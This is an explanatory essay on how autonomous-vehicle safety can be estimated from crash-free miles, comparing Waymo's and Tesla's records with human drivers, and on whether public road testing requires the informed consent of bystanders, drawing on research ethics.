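Nobody knows a new car's true crash rate, so a company has to estimate it from the miles the car has driven. If the car has a probability r of crashing in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. At 95% confidence, n crash-free miles rule out any crash rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n per mile.

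The same formula works for any event that has not yet happened, such as an injury crash or a death. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where it operates. Across the United States, 39,345 people died on the roads in 2024 over 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Miles without the event | Highest rate still possible | Compared with human injury crashes | Compared with human deaths |
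|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 per million miles | 16 times as high | 5,000 times as high |
| 500,000 | 6 per million miles | 1.6 times as high | 500 times as high |
| 800,000 | 3.75 per million miles | About equal | 300 times as high |
| 250 million | 0.012 per million miles | Far lower | About equal |

California requires 50,000 miles before a company may remove the safety driver. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and a driver five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. A clean record at this stage therefore does little to distinguish a safe car from a dangerous one. The 500,000 miles that California requires of heavy trucks are better evidence, though trucks mostly use freeways, where human crash rates are different.

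A car with 50,000 clean miles is probably much safer than the limit in the table, but the company cannot prove it from those miles alone. The miles also measure the software and the safety driver together, so the software may look safer than it is because an alert driver corrected its mistakes.

### RAND's estimate of the miles needed

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far AVs would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmarks were the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

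| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if the event never happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

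The last row is also based on an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google had 55 test vehicles at the time and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them, and that regulators should plan to revise their rules as evidence came in.

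A company needs more test miles to show that its cars are safer than human drivers if the difference is small. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. This figure is optimistic because it is based on a known and fixed human death rate, but the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and has since risen a little.

Kalra and Paddock mention that a company could test over fewer miles if society agreed to accept cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers. The company could then run a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The reduction would be larger if the cars were actually better than human drivers, but bystanders would bear the risk that the cars were slightly worse.

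Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million in the table. It drove most of those miles while running a public taxi service, so the 2016 conclusion about proving safety before release still holds. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. For injuries, it has driven well over the distance RAND thought necessary.

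### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same places. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The driverless cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers.

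The company takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. It takes human crashes from police records and leaves out freeways. Because people drive differently in different districts, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

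That last adjustment favors Waymo, but the result does not depend on it. If Waymo simply added back the missing 32%, the human rate without the adjustment would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The comparisons of serious injuries and airbag deployments use no such adjustment and show reductions at least as large.

The choice of human benchmark matters more when comparing cities.

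| | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies little, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so most of the difference between a 65% reduction and a 90% reduction comes from the human figures. An error in one city's human figures could change that city's result considerably, but only a very large error would erase Waymo's overall advantage.

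Waymo's record is weakest on rear-end collisions. It had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than expected, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Inattention by other drivers probably caused many of the 88, but a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checks the company's record using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

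The injury figure almost matches Waymo's. The results for police-reportable crashes varied more by city. Waymo had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

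IIHS analysed the data independently but relied on Waymo's mileage and on the crash reports that companies had filed. Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because people outside the company usually make them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

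These studies compare Waymo with all drivers, so they cannot directly show that it meets the careful-driver standard. In simulation, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive. A careful driver would need to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate, so Waymo probably meets the careful-driver standard too on ordinary city streets.

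It has not shown the same for freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes and have covered too few miles for a comparison.

### Tesla's record in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis have driven much less, and the company has disclosed less about them. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January 2026, one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety reports, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, while Fortune cites a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles. On these figures, Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four to eight times as often as human drivers.

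The comparison is unfair to Tesla because companies must report small contacts that a private driver would ignore. If the 22% share that IIHS found applied to Tesla, about three of the 14 crashes would count, or one every 260,000 miles. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 90,000 miles to one every 1.3 million. Tesla's 800,000 miles are too few to tell whether its cars were safer than the average driver in Austin or several times more dangerous.

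In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents", and its head of AI gave the mileage on an earnings call (Compton, 2026). "Notable" is not a category in the federal reporting rules. If it means that nobody was hurt, by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate. An average human driver would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash.

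*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service. That number means little without the mileage. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* ("The first two months did not go so well for Tesla's robotaxis") reports that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. Two others, both with reported injuries, happened outside the taxi service, at higher speeds in tests with a test driver aboard. Bystanders who worry most about driverless cars may therefore be overlooking the risk from supervised tests.

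IIHS points out that Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other companies.

### Why one company's record does not cover another's

Waymo's results show that software can drive more safely than people on city streets. Supporters of lighter regulation often cite them as evidence about AVs in general, but a newcomer has different sensors, software and streets, and may have a different attitude to safety. Uber and Waymo were both testing in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

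Waymo defends combining the results of many software versions by pointing out that safety researchers routinely combine several manufacturers' products when they evaluate a technology such as automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for judging what a technology has achieved overall. But automatic braking is a narrow function that assists a human driver, so a poor version leaves the driver no worse off in most situations. No human backs up a poor automated driving system unless a safety driver is paying attention.

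Even Waymo's driving record applies only loosely to its next software version. But Waymo tests each release before deploying it, and its long record is some evidence that this process works. A newcomer has not driven enough miles to provide such evidence for its own process.

Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas told Axios for its April 2026 report *Texas Testbed* that the main difficulty is how the cars behave in rare and unfamiliar situations. He favours a "dynamic" certification that would keep assessing cars after deployment. This would help to catch faults that appear with an update, but it would not help a regulator decide whether to let a new company start testing on public roads.

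Early in testing, a regulator can still limit the total harm by limiting the miles. Suppose a prototype has ten times the average human rate of both injury crashes and deaths. Over 50,000 miles it would have about two injury crashes on average, and the chance of a death would be about 0.6%. Over 50 million miles it would kill about six people on average. It is sensible to start with a small, well-supervised fleet, even though the early miles show little about the car's safety, because a mistake about that safety does much less harm at that scale.

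### RAND's argument against waiting

Caution also leads to more deaths if it delays cars that are safer than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing AVs on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the difference with two scenarios.

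| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Share of U.S. driving reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 because they learn from the miles they drive. They also have 20 more years to replace human drivers. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them and in the short run in most.

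The model's results depend on assumptions that the user supplies. It calculates the deaths that would follow from them but, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, does not predict how quickly people will adopt AVs or how quickly the cars will improve. Finding the same answer in 500 scenarios is reassuring only if the scenarios include the ways in which early introduction might go wrong.

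Kalra acknowledged that a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was a co-founder and the president of the AV company Nuro, and stated that neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the work.

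The argument assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. By the formula in RAND's 2016 report, confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who set the threshold at 10% safer could easily approve a car that was 10% worse. RAND's researchers admitted that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Waymo's history also weakens the claim that companies must sell millions of barely adequate cars to improve them quickly. Waymo has reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand vehicles, long before 2035. The reduction in deaths may be different, and a larger fleet might have improved faster.

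Requiring one newcomer to run another few months of supervised tests delays only that company, and people can still ride with a safer one. Supporters of RAND's argument could reply that even short delays cause many deaths. In the two scenarios, a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 a year, but that figure applies to a delay for the whole country.

### Cars that are less safe than human drivers

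Sparrow and Howard (2017), two philosophers at Monash University in Australia, focus on the people a car puts at risk. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, they argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are less safe than human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard hold that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. They concede that ordinary driving already imposes such risks, and governments tolerate more risk than they need to, for instance by not lowering speed limits. But the public resents danger that travel does not require, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. A driverless car that drives worse than a person adds danger of this kind, because its passenger could have travelled in an ordinary car.

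They object to excess risk whoever or whatever is driving, so they apply the same reasoning to people. Once driverless cars pose less risk to others than human drivers do, they argue, anyone who insists on driving adds needless danger, and the law should eventually forbid it. Human drivers would then be, they write, "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

Sparrow and Howard could accept RAND's early scenario, because it begins with cars that are already 10% safer than the average driver. RAND's calculation therefore does not justify putting a car on the road that drives worse than a person. To justify that, a company would need a further argument that the extra deaths during testing are necessary to prevent more deaths later, and that no safer way of testing would teach it as much.

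Sparrow and Howard's paper concerns sales, but in one footnote they argue that driverless cars should not be on the roads at all unless they are safer than human drivers. If that covers testing, it creates a problem, because developers need road tests to make the cars safer. The obvious solution is to judge the software and the safety driver together, since a weak system with an alert supervisor may be no more dangerous than an ordinary car. Sparrow and Howard accept that trained professionals can resist inattention to some extent, though Uber's crash in Tempe shows how badly a company can fail to keep its safety drivers attentive.

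A workable rule for regulators is that the car and its supervisor together should pose no more risk than a human driver, and that the company should have to show why it expects them to meet that standard. It cannot show this with crash statistics at the start of testing, so it would have to rely on track results, low speeds, a second person in the car and monitoring of the safety driver's attention.

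### Who bears the risk

A driverless car can be safer than the average human driver and still crash more often than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small percentage of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths. If 90 of every 100 drivers have one crash each over some distance and the other ten have 31 each, the average is four. A driverless car that has three crashes over the same distance is better than the average but has three times as many crashes as 90% of drivers.

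Philosophers disagree about whether such a car should be on the road. A consequentialist, who judges policies by their overall results, would allow it because total deaths would fall. A Kantian, who holds that each person matters as an end in themselves, might object that the policy sacrifices the safety of careful people for the benefit of others, and might wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard think governments should generally reason as consequentialists about public health, and they expect engineers to close the gap between an average car and an excellent one quickly.

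The objection is strongest for careful drivers who become passengers, since they give up their own good driving. Pedestrians have less reason to object because they meet careful and reckless drivers alike, so replacing an average driver with a slightly better machine makes crossing the street safer. But that is true only if the car replaces a human driver, and most test drives don't replace one.

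Pedestrians have reason to object if the average covers every kind of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, ten of which hurt a pedestrian, and a driverless car has 60 over the same distance, 20 of which hurt a pedestrian. The driverless car is 40% safer overall but twice as dangerous to pedestrians, and its passengers get most of the benefit. Waymo's figures show no such pattern, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. A new company's figures might, and a regulator would see this only by requiring separate figures for each group.

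The risk of testing is also concentrated geographically. Uber's cars drove their loop in Tempe about 50,000 times, so people who lived or worked along it met them far more often than anyone else in Arizona. If AVs eventually save a million lives, the people who benefit will be spread across the country and over several decades, and few of them will have lived on a test route. A company can reduce the imbalance by varying its routes and keeping immature software off streets where many people walk, but it then loses some of the experience that testing is meant to provide.

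## Whether bystanders must consent

Nobody asked Elaine Herzberg, or the people who lived along Uber's test loop in Tempe, whether they accepted the risk of its test cars. A drug company cannot try out a new medicine on people without asking them first. Some philosophers and safety advocates think AV companies should face a similar rule. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing an AV on public roads is an experiment.
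2. The experiment puts bystanders at risk.
3. Exposing people to the risks of an experiment requires their informed consent, meaning a free decision to accept the risk by someone who understands it and could refuse.
4. Bystanders have not given that consent.
5. So testing AVs on public roads is wrong.

Most critics of road testing accept something like the premises but stop short of the conclusion. In the Oxford University Press teaching case *Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?*, Robert Reed describes AVs on the freeway as an experiment "that few of us have consented to join", then asks students what to do about it. According to Consumer Reports, road safety experts worried that cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers did not know they were part of Tesla's testing with its customers. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, spoke of "Human Guinea pigs", according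 to Stanford CIS's *Future Safety of Autonomous Vehicles Highlighted at Conference*, but his proposal was milder. He thought such tests should perhaps need clearance from an ethics board, because a car's software affects many people besides its users, according to Newcomb's *Are Autonomous Vehicle Tests a Public Hazard?*.

### Millar and Heppner's three principles

Millar and Heppner make the most developed case. They call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, whatever its makers designed it to do. Vaccines and driving software both meet this definition, but only vaccine makers have to protect the people they test on. Millar and Heppner propose borrowing three principles from medical ethics.

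The first is informed consent. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential to research on human beings. Millar and Heppner write that, for software, consent requires a company to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Click-through licence agreements would not be enough.

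The second is the standard of care. Doctors who test a new treatment must normally not withhold the best proven one from patients, so a company testing an AV should leave proven safety features working. Uber turned off its Volvo's emergency braking. The third is the reporting of harm. Regulators or industry bodies could set a level of harm at which testing must stop, and companies could publish what they know about side effects so that people can make an informed choice.

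A company can follow the last two principles without asking anyone's permission. American crash reporting already meets part of the third, though neither the federal order nor California's rules set a level of harm that automatically halts a test. The consent principle is much harder to apply on a street. One of Millar and Heppner's cases is a Facebook experiment that altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study their emotions. Facebook could have sent each user a message through their account, but an AV company does not know who will cross the road in front of its car. Millar and Heppner do not specify how to apply or enforce their principles, and they say they do not want to impose onerous testing requirements. They would allow road tests under stricter conditions, so they do not reach the fifth step either.

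### What the drug-trial comparison supports

The comparison with medicine can support either side. Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in The New York Times. Researchers end a trial early if a treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical, and the neurosurgeon thought the evidence for driverless cars had become that strong. Schneier contrasts this with the view of an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as AV testing has. The author adds that a drug company could not excuse deaths in its trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

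Several readers replied under Schneier's post that this misdescribes drug trials. People often die during trials, especially trials of cancer drugs, and the safety question is whether more die with the drug than without it. The readers are right about that, so a count of deaths in AV testing proves little without an estimate of the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

But their reply is about when to stop a trial, not whether it may begin, which is where consent matters. Researchers must get each competent patient's consent even if the drug has done well so far. The people in the neurosurgeon's placebo group had also agreed to take part. If one company's drug succeeds, its rivals still have to test their own. Similarly, Waymo's crash record does not show that a newcomer's car is safe.

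### Whether a road test is an experiment

Like autonomous vehicles, learner drivers are unproven, and they practise among pedestrians who have not agreed to it. A new car model can have faults that appear only after thousands have been sold. If uncertainty alone made something an experiment requiring the public's consent, learner drivers and new models would require it too.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, a new bridge of a known design is not experimental. Learner drivers are similarly familiar, because insurers know how often they crash and instructors know their usual mistakes. Most of a new car model is familiar too. But nobody has comparable knowledge of a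 new company's driving software, and a fault in it can appear in the whole fleet at once.

Under this definition, a technology can be experimental in one respect and established in another. Van de Poel's example is nuclear power, which has decades of operating experience, but the storage of its waste for up to 10,000 years has hardly begun. Waymo has long experience of city streets but was still discovering in November 2026 how its cars behaved around closed freeway lanes. So the first premise is true of nearly every prototype and becomes less true of a company as its cars gain experience. Eriksson would apply it for longer, because European regulators keep learning about a vehicle from the public roads after they approve it.

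American law defines research more narrowly. The Common Rule, the federal regulations that protect people in research, defines it as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. A company fixing its own product may not meet that definition, and the rule mainly covers work that the federal government funds or carries out. Privately funded drug trials need consent under separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, but cars have no equivalent. This gap explains why AV companies do not need an ethics board's approval, but it does not morally justify leaving the law as it is.

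### Whether a test adds to the risk

If AVs reduce crashes, bystanders might be safer with them on the road and have no added risk to consent to. This argument against requiring consent works for a robotaxi with a good safety record, but not for a prototype carrying no passengers, because its trips don't replace human-driven ones and all of their risk is added.

The added risk may still be very small. Suppose ten test cars, each with a safety driver, drive a total of 50,000 miles in a district and cause injury crashes at five times the average human rate of 3.77 per million miles. They would cause about one injury crash. If residents and visitors drive 200 million miles a year in the same district, they would cause about 750, so a resident could not detect the difference in their own safety.

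Companies also change the risk on people's streets without calling it a test. Lin points out that the navigation app Waze sends drivers through quiet neighbourhoods, which may endanger children who play there. Few people think Waze needs the consent of every family on those streets, although some towns have responded by closing roads to through traffic. Anyone who thinks AV tests need consent but Waze does not has to base that distinction on the tests being experiments, because the risks may be similar in size.

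### People at risk from research who are not its subjects

The third premise relies on a medical rule for research subjects, the people who take the drug. A pedestrian is more like someone a medical study endangers without enrolling, such as the sexual partner of a vaccine trial participant or a neighbour of a home where researchers use pesticide.

Research ethics has no settled rule for bystanders. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a review of guidelines and scholarship, found that some sources hardly consider them and others protect them more than participants. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the US federal rules mention a duty to minimise risks only to subjects, which leads some writers to question whether ethics boards should consider anyone else. Seema Shah, a bioethicist quoted in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*,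 described the existing protections as scattered.

The most relevant official advice is *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary. The Common Rule requires researchers to report unanticipated problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but apart from special provisions on pregnancy it does not explicitly deal with harm to non-subjects. The committee recommended that ethics boards still identify and try to minimise such harm if the risk is greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. It did not recommend asking for the consent of the people affected, but said a board may ask researchers to inform them, or may decide that this is unnecessary or impracticable.

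So the medical rule that the argument relies on does not cover the people the argument is about. A defender of the third premise can reply that the medical rule is wrong. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel 2026) cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch's point that participants and bystanders matter equally, so it is hard to justify protecting one group so much less. *Minimal or reasonable?* (Fernandez Lynch 2020) considers how much risk researchers may impose on bystanders who have not consented. Steel also cites an expert report on proposed studies that would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Because third parties generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves or consent, the report required researchers to reduce that risk to near zero, a stricter standard than most codes set.

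*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that some writers think researchers should get consent from at-risk third parties or local communities, and that researchers could avoid needing this consent by isolating the infected volunteers. An AV company cannot isolate its cars from the public, because it tests on public roads to expose the cars to unpredictable people.

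The best reason to think that pedestrians are more than bystanders is that some road tests depend on them. A test of how an AV responds to people who step off the kerb needs people to step off the kerb, and the car's cameras record them. A pesticide study, by contrast, would go just as well if the neighbours were away. In 2016 SACHRP considered a similar case, trials that assign whole groups or places to a treatment, and recommended treating everyone exposed as a research subject, even those about whom the researchers collect no data. A company that sent test cars into some districts and compared crashes there with crashes elsewhere would be running something close to such a trial.

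A company that tests on public roads relies on the presence of pedestrians for information that it will sell as part of a product, even though it needs no particular pedestrian and is trying to avoid them all. That reliance supports a duty to tell people about the test and give them some influence over it. Whether it also supports an individual right to refuse depends on whether such a right could work among strangers on a street.

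### When researchers may go ahead without consent

Even research subjects do not always have to consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review, found that all the national and international guidelines it examined allowed a waiver only if the research posed no more than minimal risk. Several also required the research to have important social value.

Whether an AV test poses minimal risk depends on how the risk is compared. Some of the guidelines consider the extra risk to a person from being in the study. In the district with ten test cars, the test would add about one injury crash to 750, which looks minimal. But a pedestrian who steps out in front of one of those cars is five times as likely to be hurt as in front of an ordinary car, so for that person the risk is well above normal. The first comparison suits a regulator deciding how many test cars to permit, while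 the second is better for finding a specific blind spot, such as Uber's software not expecting pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Another exception covers emergency research, which may carry much more than minimal risk. American researchers may enrol unconscious patients in trials of emergency treatment if obtaining consent is impracticable. They must first publicise the trial and consult the community where it will take place. According to Steel, the FDA expects researchers to consider what the community tells them but does not require them to follow it.

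AV companies could adopt a similar procedure, since they also deal with people they cannot ask individually. The medical exception has a stronger justification, though. An unconscious patient needs some treatment immediately, and the experimental one may save their life. A pedestrian gains nothing from encountering a test car, and the company could usually delay the test.

### The objection that nobody could move

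Steel, who works at the U.S. National Institutes of Health, rejects the principle that people may refuse any risk that others impose on them. Drivers impose a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian they pass, and nobody thinks they should ask first. Steel imagines a person in an upstairs flat who slightly raises the risk to a pedestrian by going out to drive, but slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses on the neighbour below by staying at home. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each forbid what endangers them, the person upstairs would not be permitted to do either.

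This defeats a universal right of veto, but the third premise requires only a narrower right to refuse risks from experiments. A company can always decline to run a test, so the difficulty in Steel's example does not arise. The narrower right has a practical problem, though, because with thousands of people on a route, one refusal would stop the test, however much the others wanted it.

Van de Poel points out that the risks of technology are often collective, and credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the objection that requiring consent would then give every affected person a veto, whatever the benefit to society. Medicine seldom faces this problem because each patient can refuse a drug without stopping others from taking it. It may also be impossible to identify everyone affected by a technology. If the technology is new, the information a rational person would need before consenting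 may not exist yet, since a company testing to discover unknown faults cannot describe them in advance.

### Hansson and van de Poel on fair exposure

Hansson's alternative starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others. That right may be overridden if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly fits this, since a pedestrian who faces danger from delivery vans also receives deliveries and may endanger others when driving.

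Road testing fits Hansson's criterion less well. Residents of Washington, D.C., have lived among test cars that they could not yet hire. They may benefit later, or from cars improved elsewhere, and people who never ride in an AV may still be safer crossing the street. But these benefits are uncertain, and the company benefits much more directly. A company could improve its case under this criterion by opening its service early in the neighbourhoods where it tested.

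Van de Poel wants society to introduce technologies gradually and learn from the results, in response to what the British scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know its effects. Once they know the effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Small, reversible trials can avoid this dilemma, so van de Poel's account is more favorable to road testing than the five-step argument. Van de Poel also sets 16 conditions, several of which replace individual consent. Companies testing in California meet some of these conditions better than others.

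| Van de Poel's condition | Tests under California's rules |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn the risks | The company must test under controlled conditions first, and judges the results itself |
| Somebody can adapt or stop the experiment | The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit |
| The experiment grows in deliberate steps | Tests with a safety driver come before driverless tests |
| Subjects are informed | Local authorities receive notice of driverless tests; companies need not notify residents |
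| Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | The state does; cities have no veto |
| Subjects can influence it | People could comment on the draft rules, but residents have no formal say in a particular test |
| Subjects can withdraw | Only by avoiding the streets |
| Harm is reversible or compensated | The company must be able to pay $5 million in damages |

The gaps are mostly in the conditions that protect people's control over their own exposure. Van de Poel allows a strong enough moral reason to override any condition on the list. For instance, someone might accept that pedestrians cannot withdraw if those pedestrians had more information and influence. Van de Poel also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, which matters most for children, whose parents would have to consent on their behalf.

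### Individual, tacit and hypothetical consent

The fourth premise is that bystanders have not consented. This is plainly true of individual consent, so companies defending their tests would have to rely on some other kind.

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct, which might include walking down a street where test cars drive. But conduct shows agreement only if the person knows about the risk and has a reasonable alternative. David Hume made this objection in the 18th century to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He compared it to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea. Somebody who has to cross a test route to reach work is in a similar position, though their alternatives are less extreme.

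Tacit consent is more plausible where people choose to enter a test area. *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a paper written for the Dutch road authority, describes special zones for testing robots in Japanese cities including Fukuoka, Osaka and Tsukuba. Companies first prove the robots safe in a laboratory. The zones have signs, people who enter them receive information, and insurance may cover unexpected damage. Santoni de Sio regards learning by trial and error on ordinary roads as irresponsible, however good the eventual result, and offers the zones as an alternative that still allows testing among real people. Such zones would work well in a business park or a harbour, but people in a city centre could not easily avoid the risk, even if signs warned them of it.

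Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if someone explained the test and asked them. It is a sensible check on whether a test is reasonable. An informed person might well accept a slow test car with two attentive employees aboard and refuse Uber's 2018 arrangement. But predicting that people would agree is not the same as obtaining their consent. Doctors must ask a conscious patient before operating, even if the patient would probably agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, failure to obtain consent can be grounds for a claim of negligence or battery in American law.

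### What people accept when researchers ask them

Pollsters tend to ask whether people would ride in an AV, not whether they accept tests on their street. The January 2026 survey on crash reporting shows that people want information, but it does not measure their willingness to be near a test.

Emergency medicine has better evidence, because researchers have gone back to people they enrolled without consent. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* covered 93 patients and relatives from a trial that gave plasma to injured people in air ambulances. Before learning the trial's result, 90% were glad that they or their relative had been in it, and 88% agreed with the decision to enrol them without consent. Slightly fewer, 82%, supported waiving consent for the trial in general.

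The same share, 82%, thought it important to consult the community or publicise such trials beforehand, so people can approve of a test and still want notice of it. Yet none of the 93 had heard of the trial through the publicity, and none knew that they could have opted out by wearing a wristband. If they had known, 8.6% would have opted out, even though the treatment might have saved their lives.

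These results probably overstate what pedestrians would accept. The respondents had been badly hurt, or were close to someone who had been, and the trial might have helped the patients. Some patients died, but no respondent was a healthy stranger whom the experiment had injured. A comparable survey for AVs would need to include people like the woman whom a Cruise car dragged in San Francisco.

### Whether a permit is collective consent

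Collective consent is a decision that a group makes for its members, usually through elected representatives. Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote an engineering ethics textbook, proposed something like it in the 1980s and 1990s. Companies would widely publish the information that a rational person needs, and a group of people with similar interests and exposure would consent for the rest. Van de Poel asks whether that group would have to be unanimous, which would let any member veto the decision. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented in the medical sense, although the procedure may still respect them.

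Steel argues that communities in democratic states already give this kind of permission through the law. A researcher who follows the rules of a legitimate government has the community's permission, and further consultation is valuable but not obligatory. On this view, a company with a California permit has the collective consent of Californians. If collective consent is enough for the third premise, the fourth would then be false.

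Some permissions are better evidence of collective consent than others. Uber's tests in Arizona rested on a governor's executive order, not a statute. New York's law is temporary, so the public's representatives regularly get a chance to refuse, whereas most state permissions have no expiry date.

The harder cases arise when a state overrules a city, as Texas does by law and California did over robotaxis in San Francisco. One could argue that the state consented but the people who encounter the cars did not.

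Steel, responding to a similar worry about medical research, argues that there is no natural place to draw the boundary of the community. Steel's example is a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Gay men had a special interest in whether the trial went ahead, but any growth in resistance to the antibiotic could affect everyone in France, so letting a single group decide would ignore the others. Similarly, a city's refusal to allow driverless trucks could affect freight and road safety across a state. And if San Francisco can overrule California, a neighbourhood might claim the right to overrule San Francisco.

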